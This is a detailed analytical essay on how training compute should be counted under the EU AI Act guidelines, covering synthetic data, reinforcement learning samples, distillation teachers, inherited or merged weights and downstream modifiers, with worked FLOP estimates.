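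Sharing matters a lot in practice for research, where hundreds of runs can use one dataset. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used about 3,500 H100 GPU-hours to generate tasks and simulated environments, compared with 61,000 for its experiments. The largest group of experiments had 324 runs, averaging roughly 100 GPU-hours each. Generation was a small part of the project's compute, but it used as much as about 35 of those runs.

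### Answers sampled during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data. The generator and the student are the same size, and all of the data is synthetic, so the formula reduces to 1 ÷ (3 × r). If the model trains once on every attempt, writing the attempts takes one-third as much compute as the updates. Developers often drop problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because there is no difference in score to learn from. If they drop three-quarters of the attempts, writing takes four-thirds as much compute as the updates.

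All of these attempts, including the discarded ones, count toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In April 2025 the AI Office listed reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of training itself. Under the July guidelines, the attempts count whether they are treated as private synthetic data or fall under the general rule.

The distinction could matter if a developer published the attempts and claimed the exemption for public data. The wording arguably allows this, but the result would be strange, since the model produced the attempts inside its own training run and their origin is not in doubt. The general rule fits better. Tasks that another model invents for reinforcement learning are also borderline. The student practises on them without learning to reproduce their text, so paragraph 120 fits them loosely, but the general rule covers them because they contribute to what the student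 can do.

The forward passes that score the attempts are separate from sampling and should count, because the exclusion for reward models covers training them but not running them.

### Data from another company's model

Paragraph 120 makes no exception for private data that someone else's model generated. A developer that pays to use such a model usually knows how many tokens it sent and received and how many answers it rejected, but not how many parameters the model has. A developer that buys a finished dataset may not know the rejection rate either.

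The AI Office acknowledged both problems in its April 2025 working document. It proposed letting providers use "reasonable estimates" when precise information was impractical to obtain, if they documented their method. It expected to revise this approach as technology changed. The July guidelines have no separate rule for outside data, so providers have to rely on the general 30% margin.

SYNTH offers a case where most of the inputs are known. To train the models that wrote the corpus, the team first made 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned 133.2 million tokens. The team left these calls out of its GPU-hours, and Google has not disclosed the model's size. One can still put bounds on the compute:

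- With 100 billion active parameters, writing the tokens would take 2 × 100 billion × 133.2 million, or about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 0.6% of the team's estimate for producing the final corpus.
- With 1 trillion active parameters, it would take 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 6%.
- If each call also included 5,000 tokens of input, the larger model would have processed about 540 million tokens in all. The compute would be 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or 25%.

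Both sizes and the input length are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out any hidden reasoning not included in the reported output. Still, it shows that a provider can often establish that an unknown is too small to matter, and that prompt length can matter as much as model size. The Gemini text was also used to train only the generators, not the released models, so it might not count at all under the exclusions for training other models.

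An unknown rejection rate creates more uncertainty, because it can change the estimate of generation compute by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a provider used 8 × 10^24 FLOP of its own compute and bought a dataset that took between 0.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate. The total is between 8.3 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both ends of that range are within 14% of the midpoint, 9.65 × 10^24, so the midpoint easily meets the 30% margin as an estimate, but the model may still be above the threshold.

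The provider could ask the seller for the missing retention rate, which the seller can state without revealing how its filter works. For example, *RePro* (2025), a study of another rephrasing method, excluded REWIRE from one comparison because the quality score REWIRE used as its cutoff was not public. But the REWIRE team had published the share that passed, which is all anyone estimating compute needs.

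### The objection that tracking is infeasible

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked the authorities to drop the requirement. The document doesn't name its author, but according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbying, Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, sent it to the German economics ministry on 23 June 2025, less than a month before the Commission published the guidelines.

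Microsoft argued that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mixture, because a generated dataset is unlikely to end up there in full. It also argued that it is "technically infeasible to isolate compute" for the parts of a dataset that may be synthetic.

The first argument is weaker against the final text. Because discarded samples count, a provider can count the whole batch without tracing which generated documents passed the filter. It must still trace them when several models use different parts of the same dataset.

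The second claim is too strong in general. The SYNTH team added up its generation jobs from cluster records, and Yu and Xiong separated generating text from training the generators and from pre-training. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports generation separately from about 1,000 GPU-hours of failed runs, calibration and pilots, although for closed models it could give only a bill of about $2,800. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* uses exported records of all 554 training and evaluation jobs in the researchers' workspace, and gives generation as a number of requests and tokens. Microsoft itself wrote in the same document that compute is a "readily trackable metric", which providers would have to track anyway to work out their energy use.

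But these were small projects in which a few people ran every job and knew its purpose. At a large company, many teams share the same chips, and a training mixture can include datasets that other teams generated years earlier, then edited and merged with human text. If nobody recorded which model generated each dataset, records of chip use won't show it. For new data, the company can store the generator's name and the number of tokens it read and wrote alongside each dataset, and calculate the compute from those. For older data, it would have to estimate the compute, with the same uncertainty as a buyer who knows neither the generator nor the rejection rate.

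## Teacher models and distillation

A developer that distils a model has to run a teacher, just as it runs a generator to produce synthetic data. Someone also had to train the teacher, which can take more compute than the rest of the project combined. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training from the student's cumulative compute. They are less explicit about the compute used to run the teacher, but the better reading is that it counts.

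### How a student learns from a teacher

To train a student on a teacher's text, the developer needs only the text, so the teacher can be another company's model behind a paid interface. The teacher can also generate the text long before the student exists. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), developers routinely collect step-by-step reasoning from leading models and fine-tune smaller open models on it.

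To train a student on the teacher's probabilities instead, the developer runs the teacher over a text, which people may have written, and adjusts the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's at every position. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, combined this with ordinary training:

**loss = (1 − α) × error on the actual next token + α × distance from the teacher's probabilities**

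With α at 0 the student ignores the teacher, and with α at 1 it learns from nothing else.

In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a task and the teacher scores each token of the attempt. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, give the usual score as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about +1.1 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is about −2.3 and training makes it less likely. The teacher has to run throughout training because the student's attempts change as it learns. One variant they tested compares the teacher with its own version from before reinforcement learning. Every token then passes through two models of the teacher's size,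 which doubles the compute for scoring.

Developers of well-known models use these methods. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, list Google's Gemma and Gemini among the families in which pre-training with a teacher produced better models than ordinary pre-training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that developers increasingly pre-train the best small language models this way, and cites Alibaba's Qwen3 as one example. Bao and colleagues also cite Qwen3, with two reports from 2026, as evidence that developers widely use on-policy distillation when post-training leading models. The number of unreleased teachers is harder to determine, because a developer can publish a student without identifying its teacher.

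### The three parts of the cost

Let N_s and N_t be the parameters of the student and the teacher, D the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_t the number the teacher trained on. Distillation then has three costs:

- training the student: 6 × N_s × D
- running the teacher: 2 × N_t × D
- training the teacher: 6 × N_t × D_t

Haffoudhi and colleagues add the first two to calculate a distillation run's compute. For on-policy distillation, they also add 2 × N_s for each token the student generates. Their formula includes only one teacher pass per training token, so a developer that discards some of the teacher's answers has to divide the teacher's term by the fraction it keeps, as with other synthetic data.

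Running the teacher takes N_t ÷ (3 × N_s) times as much compute as training the student, where N_t and N_s are the sizes of the teacher and student. The two take equal compute when the teacher is three times the student's size. The student's training is a relatively small part of the total only when the teacher is much larger than that, although *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes it as relatively small.

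Haffoudhi and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts teacher with 26 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. Distilling it into a student with 4 billion parameters took 1.27 × 10^18 FLOP. If the teacher had used all its parameters on every token, distillation would have taken about two and a half times as much compute.

At the scale of a commercial model, each part can matter on its own. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters pre-trains on 15 trillion tokens, using probabilities from a 400-billion-parameter teacher that also trained on 15 trillion:

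| Part | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Running the teacher | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The student's own training compute is far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the compute used to run the teacher is enough on its own to exceed it.

### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, studied how to divide a compute budget between a teacher and a student. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. From the results they fitted a formula for the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They then compared distillation with ordinary training at the same total compute, under four ways of counting the teacher:

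| Teacher compute counted | Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | A teacher exists and its outputs are free | Distillation, up to a budget that grows with the student's size |
| Running | A teacher exists, but the developer has to run it for this student | Distillation, again only up to a certain budget |
| Training | The developer trains a teacher and stores its outputs for many students | Ordinary training |
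| Training and running | The developer trains and runs a teacher for one student | Ordinary training |

If the teacher's training compute is counted, the best distilled student is always worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the same total compute. A developer who has no teacher and needs only one student is therefore better off training it directly. The comparison changes if the teacher has other uses, such as being a product itself or teaching a whole family of models.

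A law that excludes the teacher's training understates the compute used in distillation. Busbridge and colleagues calculated the best way to divide a compute budget when the teacher's training is included. For students with more than about 10 billion parameters and budgets of 10^25 FLOP or more, roughly a third should go to each of training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. A project that divided 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP this way would report 1.0 × 10^25 if the law excluded only the teacher's training. For students with fewer than about 3 billion parameters, little of a budget this large should go to training the teacher, so the exclusion would lower the reported total by less. These splits are extrapolations, since no single training run within the study's range of model sizes and token counts could have used more than about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

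Their formula also implies that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. Lu and Liu's experiments support this in part. They trained 24 teachers and paired each with a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 50 billion tokens. Two of the teachers predicted held-out text almost equally well, although one had taken 2.7 times as much compute to train as the other, by the formula 6 × N × D. These two teachers improved the student's prediction of held-out text by similar amounts (3.3% and 3.0%), but their gains on 15 benchmarks differed more (4.3% and 3.4%).

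More compute in the teacher did not reliably mean a better student:

| Teacher | Teacher's training compute, relative to the student's | Student's gain on benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 6 | 4.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 28 | 2.8% |

The gains are relative to a baseline accuracy of about 40%, so the lower two rows differ by well under one percentage point, some of which may be noise. Still, the largest teacher took almost five times as much compute as the middle one and gave no visible benefit. Busbridge and colleagues saw the same pattern, which researchers call the capacity gap. Past some point, a better teacher becomes harder for the student to imitate.

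Bao and colleagues found that in on-policy distillation, a teacher's own performance did not determine how useful it was. They took Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained a maths teacher at each size with reinforcement learning, and tried all 25 teacher-student pairings. The student with 0.5 billion parameters reached 40.8% accuracy with the 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one. When teachers had the same test score, the smaller one produced the better student. The earlier formula describes pre-training and predicts loss rather than maths scores, so these results don't refute it.

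They also found that students larger than their teachers always ended up better than them. When a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher trains a 14-billion-parameter student, the teacher's scoring uses less than 1% of the distillation run's compute, so it hardly matters whether a rule counts it.

Distillation can use compute less efficiently than ordinary training, even when the teacher's training isn't counted. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained one small student with three teachers of increasing size and included the teachers' forward passes in the compute count. Distillation needed less data, but in two of the three cases it used compute less efficiently than ordinary training.

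### Reusing a teacher's outputs

A developer can store a teacher's text or probabilities and train many students on them. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* measured how much reuse it takes for distillation to save electricity. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo-2 family, and the students had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each student on existing answers, on the teacher's probabilities and on the teacher's text. Every run used one H100 chip, and they logged its power draw every half-second to separate the energy used to run the teacher from the energy used to train the student.

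Running the teacher took 11.0 kWh for probabilities and 10.6 kWh for text, whatever the size of the student. Distilled students needed less energy to train than ordinary ones, because their loss stopped improving sooner. The number of students needed to recover the teacher's energy is therefore:

**break-even number = energy to run the teacher ÷ (energy to train an ordinary student − energy to train a distilled student)**

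| | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary student, training | 6.30 kWh | 18.45 kWh | 33.15 kWh |
| Student trained on probabilities | 5.20 kWh | 16.35 kWh | 30.05 kWh |
| Student trained on teacher's text | 5.35 kWh | 16.60 kWh | 28.65 kWh |
| Break-even number, probabilities | 10.0 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Break-even number, text | 11.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Larger students break even sooner because each one saves more energy. At 13 billion parameters, though, the ordinary student averaged 99% of the teacher's score across five benchmarks, while the distilled students averaged 82% and 85%, so a developer could break even on energy and still prefer the ordinary model.

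The break-even numbers also leave out the teacher's training. Training a 32-billion-parameter teacher on just 1 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With H100 chips running at half their peak speed and drawing the study's average of 0.65 kW each, that would use about 70,000 kWh. Counting that energy would raise the break-even number for the 7-billion-parameter student from about 5 to more than 30,000.

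The teacher's outputs are less reusable in on-policy distillation, because each student generates different outputs and the teacher has to score each new set. The developer can still reuse the teacher itself.

### Ten students with one teacher

Suppose a developer trains ten students like the 8-billion-parameter one above. It runs the 400-billion-parameter teacher once over the 15 trillion tokens, stores the probabilities and uses them for all ten. The count for each student depends on how much of the teacher's compute it carries:

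| Rule | FLOP counted for each student |
|---|---|
| All of the teacher's compute | 4.9 × 10^25 |
| A tenth of it | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| None of it | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| All of the running, none of the training | 1.3 × 10^25 |

Dividing by ten makes sense for energy or money because the ten shares add up to the 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP that the developer used. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026), a study of machine translation, also counts the energy that a smaller model saves in use, and compares it with the energy used to train the teacher and distill the model. The savings can outweigh the energy used in production if the model has many users, but not if it has few.

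For a capability threshold, splitting the teacher's compute among its students has the same flaw as splitting the compute used to generate a shared synthetic corpus. The total for the first student released would start at 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below 10^25 once the developer had trained a sixth. If the teacher also served customers directly, the shares would be arbitrary, because nobody could say how much of its training was for those customers. Each student's total should therefore include all of a given item of compute or none of it.

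Whether it is more accurate to count all of the teacher's training compute or none of it depends on how much the student inherits. DistilBERT kept nearly all of its teacher's capabilities, so leaving out the teacher badly understates what went into it. Lu and Liu's students gained only a few per cent, so adding the largest teacher's training compute, 28 times their own, would badly overstate what went into them. No fixed share of the teacher's training compute would suit both cases. A rule that counts the compute used to run the teacher, but not to train it, is easier to apply because the developer can usually measure or estimate how much it ran the teacher for this student, while the teacher's training compute may be another company's secret.

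### What the EU exclusion covers

Paragraph 122 of the Commission's guidelines excludes compute "used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", meaning teacher models. It also excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions. A value function estimates, partway through an attempt, how well the attempt will turn out.

Both items are about training these models, but neither mentions running them. A teacher's forward passes clearly contribute to the student's capabilities, so they count under the general rule in paragraph 119. A teacher's written answers are also synthetic data, so paragraph 120 applies unless those answers are public.

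A provider that distils on probabilities has only a weak argument for leaving out the compute used to run the teacher. It could say that it generated no data, because the teacher only read human text, and that the list in paragraph 122 consists of examples, so running a teacher might be excluded by analogy. But the exclusions for teachers and auxiliary models both use the word "train". The analogy would also make the count depend on the form of the teacher's output, since a provider would count a teacher that wrote out its answers but not the same teacher when it supplied richer information about every token. For the student in the example, the count would fall from 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to 7.2 × 10^23.

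Publishing the teacher's outputs might also remove the compute used to generate them from the student's total. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* recommends sharing stored outputs to save the energy others would use to generate them again. If the outputs are text, the exemption for public synthetic data applies. The exemption fits stored probabilities poorly, because they are easy to distinguish from ordinary web pages.

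Both exclusions apply "whether or not" the teacher or auxiliary model coincides with the model concerned, so they cover self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, for instance outputs it produced with extra information that it won't have later. The model's earlier training still counts under paragraph 119, because it updated the model's own parameters, although a literal reading of "whether or not" would let a provider leave it out because it also produced the teacher. The sensible reading is that the provider counts this training once, as the model's own, and need not add it again for the teacher.

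If the developer instead trains a new model from random weights with a teacher of the same size, the teacher's training no longer counts, but running the teacher adds a third to the student's own training compute. A student that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train would then have a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The exclusion is easier to defend for a teacher that has other uses than for one that exists only to improve the student. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* describes a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with reinforcement learning to continue partial solutions written by a 1.7-billion-parameter student, including ones that contained mistakes. The student averaged 47.7% on eight maths benchmarks with this teacher, compared with 39.4% using standard on-policy distillation from a teacher trained to solve problems from scratch, though the first method also let the teacher write parts of the solutions.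 Preparing the teacher was in substance a stage of the student's training, but under paragraph 122 the compute used for it need not be counted.

An unreleased teacher may itself fall under the AI Act. Under paragraph 53 of the guidelines, a company places a general-purpose model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. Producing a student that the company then sells could be such a process. The company could reply that the Act exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. The guidelines don't address teachers here. If teachers do count as being on the market, the company would have obligations for any teacher trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and leaving the teacher's training out of the student's count would matter less.

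### Teachers and students from the same provider

Paragraph 23 of the guidelines complicates the exclusion when one company makes both the teacher and the student. There the Commission lists distillation, merging weights and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) as techniques that make it difficult to distinguish one model from another. It gives this difficulty as its reason for treating everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as development of the same model.

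Suppose a provider pre-trains a flagship model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a small one. Training the small model and running the flagship as its teacher together take 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under paragraph 122, this is the small model's total, which is well below the threshold for systemic risk. But if paragraph 23 makes the small model part of the flagship, it has no separate total and belongs to a model with systemic risk.

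The two paragraphs fit together if the test is whether the student had a large pre-training run of its own. The guidelines define this as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. In its April 2025 working document, the AI Office stated that another such run by the same company produces a distinct model. The July text no longer includes that sentence, but it still starts a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run. Applied to distillation, the test gives these results:

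- A student that starts from random weights and learns from a teacher over trillions of tokens has its own pre-training run. It is a new model, and the teacher's training stays out of its count.
- A student that the provider had already pre-trained remains the same model. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, for example, every student was a Qwen2.5 model with its own pre-training, which would count.
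- A student that starts from a trimmed copy of the teacher's weights is a development of the teacher, and the guidelines have a separate rule that counts the compute behind inherited weights.

This reading gives both paragraphs a purpose, but paragraph 23 mentions distillation without making any of these distinctions. The Commission could treat a flagship and all its distilled versions as one model, so that the provider has to assess their risks together. That would be odd, because an identical student that another company trained on the flagship's answers would be a separate model with a count of 8 × 10^23, since paragraph 23 covers only development by the provider or on its behalf.

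The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines more strictly. According to its summary, if a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to create it must be taken into account for its distilled and quantised versions. On this reading, smaller versions of a general-purpose model would also count as general-purpose.

The firm's reading is right for quantised versions, since their weights are the original's in a different format. It is doubtful for distilled versions, because the narrower count at the 10^23 threshold covers only updates to the model's own parameters, and training a teacher updates the teacher's. The reading works best for a provider's own distilled models if paragraph 23 makes them part of the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the 10^23 criterion but does not mention distillation. New York's legislators addressed distillation directly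 in a clause of the RAISE Act that they later deleted.

The dispute matters little in practice at the lower threshold, because a distilled model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks may be general-purpose whatever its compute. If such a model's count stayed below 10^25 FLOP and it lacked high-impact capabilities of its own, it would be classified as having systemic risk only if the Commission designated it individually.

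## Base checkpoints, merged weights and modified models

Under paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines, when a model starts from another model's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's total, even if a different company paid for it. This compute is nearly all of a lightly modified model's total. A distilled student's EU total, however, can exclude its teacher's training compute.

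The guidelines have a separate test for whether a company that modifies a model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A modified model can exceed 10^25 FLOP without the company meeting that test.

### How models inherit weights

In continued pre-training, a developer trains a base checkpoint further on predicting text, usually to add knowledge of one field. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large example. The developers of the coding tool Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. They continued pre-training it on data that was mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then applied reinforcement learning.

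The team tested whether the extra pre-training helped by running it on a smaller model with three different amounts of compute, then giving all three versions the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning also received higher rewards during it.

Fine-tuning alone works the same way but with much less data. A developer can also copy a small model's weights into a larger network and train that, or prune a large model by removing the layers or units that contribute least.

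Merging combines several models with the same architecture, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights. It takes almost no compute. Averaging four models with 100 billion parameters each takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, as much as generating two tokens with one of them.

### What paragraph 121 counts

Paragraph 121 covers models created by merging or averaging weights, and models that integrate existing weights. In both cases the provider should include the compute used to train "the combined model weights". That phrase fits a single base checkpoint poorly, since nothing is combined, but the paragraph gives weight initialisation as an example of integrating existing weights. The AI Office's April 2025 draft was clearer because it counted the compute used to train "the original models".

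The rule makes sense because continued training adds to the total compute just as a longer first run would. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, saves it, and later trains it with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the final weights took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to produce.

The base model's own upstream compute, such as the compute used to generate its synthetic training data, should count too. Suppose one developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 7 × 10^24 to train a base model, and another developer continues training that model with 1.5 × 10^24. The total is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^25 with it. The systemic-risk test uses cumulative compute, so the larger figure applies, but the second developer may have no way of knowing about the synthetic data.

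The compute used to train any inherited part of a model counts, however small the part. For example, if a developer attaches an existing image-reading network to a language model, the total includes the compute used to train that network.

### Inheriting weights and inheriting outputs

Suppose a company publishes a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and two other companies build on it:

- One continues training the published weights with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its model's total is 1.05 × 10^25.
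- The other trains a new model from random weights on text that the published model wrote. Training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text takes 1 × 10^24, for a total of 7 × 10^24.

The company that used only the outputs spent more than four times as much compute as the other company, but the compute that legally counts toward its model is a third lower and stays below the threshold for systemic risk.

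I think the distinction is defensible. Copied weights bring everything the original model learned, including abilities the new developer never looked for, while a student learns only what the teacher's outputs reveal. But the guidelines use the method of transfer as a proxy for how much capability is transferred, and that amount varies a great deal with either method. A student can inherit nearly everything, as DistilBERT did, and a developer who retrains a checkpoint for long enough may keep little of the original.

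### Models that are pruned and then distilled

Some models start from another model's weights and are also trained on that model's outputs. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA pruned its own models so that they could process 128,000 tokens on a single chip with 22 GiB of memory. Pruning makes a model less accurate, so the developer has to train it again. According to slides by NVIDIA (2025), training the pruned model on the original's outputs, known as distillation, restored accuracy better than ordinary training did.

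NVIDIA has also compressed models that other companies trained, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which it cut to about 4 billion parameters. It first trained Llama further on its own data, because it did not have Meta's. If Llama 3.1 8B originally trained on 15 trillion tokens and the distillation used 400 billion, which is an upper limit, the costs were roughly:

| Part | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original training of the 8-billion-parameter model | 7.2 × 10^23 |
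| Further training on 127 billion tokens | 6.1 × 10^21 |
| Running it as the teacher | 6.4 × 10^21 |
| Training the pruned model | 9.6 × 10^21 |

Paragraph 121 includes the original training because it produced the weights that the small model started from, but paragraph 122 excludes it because that training also produced the teacher. The small model's total is 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP if paragraph 121 prevails and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP if paragraph 122 does, a difference of more than 40 times.

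Paragraph 121 should take precedence over paragraph 122. Paragraph 122 removes one reason for counting the original training compute, that the training produced a teacher model. But the small model also inherited the original model's weights, which remains a reason to count that compute.

The opposite reading would also make paragraph 121 easy to avoid, since a developer could take any base checkpoint, distil briefly from it and leave out the checkpoint's training compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a form of self-distillation in which the model, after a mistake, learns from its own probabilities for the same text with a hint inserted. On the opposite reading, Cursor could therefore leave out Kimi K2.5's training compute and most of Composer 2.5's own.

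The order of the steps can still change what counts. If the developer prunes the model after the further training, that training helped produce the inherited weights, so it counts. If the developer prunes the original and uses the further-trained version only as the teacher, the 6.1 × 10^21 FLOP of further training falls under the teacher exclusion.

A provider that keeps only half of the original model's parameters should still count all of the original's training compute, because the general rule covers all compute that contributed. The parameters were trained together, and the ones the provider kept would have had different values without the rest.

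These choices matter more for larger models. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Pruning it to 100 billion parameters and distilling over 1 trillion tokens adds 1.4 × 10^24, for a total of 3.7 × 10^25. A 100-billion-parameter student that starts from random weights and learns from the same teacher over 5 trillion tokens would total only 7 × 10^24.

### Merged models with a common ancestor

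Merged models often descend from the same base. Suppose a provider trains a base with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes four copies on different subjects with 3 × 10^23 FLOP each, and averages them. Each copy's total, including the base, is 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the four totals counts the base four times and gives 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the provider used only 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold for systemic risk.

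Paragraph 121 doesn't cover merged models that share an ancestor. The better reading is that a shared base counts once, because the AI Act refers to the amount of computation used for a model's training, and the provider trained the base once. A provider can list every training run in the merged model's ancestry and add the compute from each run once. If the models being merged have no common ancestor, their totals can be added together directly.

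Counting a shared run once per checkpoint would give absurd totals for checkpoint averaging, in which a developer averages several versions of a model saved late in one training run. Five checkpoints from the end of a 9 × 10^24 FLOP run would count as nearly 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although averaging them takes almost no additional compute.

A synthetic corpus that several models share is a different case, because its operations appear only once in each model's total.

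Someone who merges models from a public repository may not know whether the models share an ancestor. The safe assumption is that they don't, because if it's wrong, it can only make the total too high.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A downstream modifier, meaning a different company that changes the model, takes on these duties only if it becomes a provider itself. The AI Act doesn't specify when that happens. The Commission's answer changed a good deal between April and July 2025:

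| Situation | AI Office's draft, April 2025 | Guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The original is a general-purpose model | Provider if the modification takes more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Provider if it takes more than a third of the original's training compute |
| The original has systemic risk | Provider with systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | The same one-third test, and passing it brings systemic-risk duties |
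| The original has no systemic risk, but original and modification together exceed 10^25 FLOP | Provider with systemic-risk duties, if the modifier knows or should know the original's compute | No separate test |
| The modifier can neither know nor estimate the original's compute | The test that adds the two amounts does not apply | A fixed threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk |

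The draft's fixed amounts were a third of the thresholds that the AI Office was then using for the two classes of model. A change to a larger model reaches a fixed amount with less training data. Training on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6 × 10^21 for one with 100 billion, so only the change to the larger model would have exceeded the lower of the draft's two amounts. The Commission gave this as its reason for a relative test.

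Under the final test, a modifier becomes a provider when the original model accounts for less than three-quarters of the combined compute, which means the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could use nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the systemic-risk threshold, to modify it without becoming a provider.

The one-third figure is only an indication that a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test in paragraph 62. If a modifier becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk, its documentation and copyright duties cover only its own changes. A modifier that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

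This test is hard to apply to merged models. Suppose a company averages two published models with no common ancestor, each of which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under paragraph 121, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If one model is the original and the other's training counts as part of the modification, the modification is far above the one-third threshold and the company becomes a provider. If only the averaging counts, the modification used almost no compute. The guidelines don't specify which model is the original or whether the other's training counts.

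### The test that added both amounts

Section 3.2 of the guidelines, on downstream modifiers, does not include the draft's third test. The only modified models it expressly treats as having systemic risk are those whose original model already had it.

Addition still happens for a modifier that becomes a provider some other way. It then has to check its model against the 10^25 threshold like any provider, and paragraph 121 brings in the base. The difference shows when the modification is small:

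| Original | Modification | Result in April | Result in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Not a provider |
| 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Provider with systemic-risk duties, since the total is 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Not a provider |

Industry objected to adding the two amounts because modifiers often cannot know the base model's compute, and because a small change could push a model over the threshold. The first objection is weaker, because the draft test applied only to a modifier that knew the figure or could reasonably be expected to know it, but the difficulty is real. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) write that a company can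 download a model, adapt and rename it, and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. A modifier several steps down that chain might not even know which base model it has.

The complaint about small changes is stronger. In the first row of the table, the modification is 6% of the original, and it triggers full systemic-risk duties only because the original was already close to the threshold. The same work on a slightly smaller base would trigger none of them.

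The Commission's final rule resolves both points. Whether a modifier becomes a provider now depends on the size of the change relative to the original, and a modifier that doesn't know the original's compute uses a fallback threshold. For a base model without systemic risk that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the usual threshold of one third is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that can't find or estimate the base model's compute has to use the stricter fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 60 times lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to look for the original figure, and if the weights are open they can at least read off the parameter count.

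The AI Office had wanted to add the original model's compute to the modifier's because a base model below 10^25 FLOP has never had a systemic-risk assessment, so nobody does one unless the modifier does. The Commission's tradeoff can leave a modified model above 10^25 without an assessment, but the gap is narrow. If a modification uses no more than a third of the original model's compute, it can take the total past 10^25 only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24, and the total can't exceed about 1.3 × 10^25.

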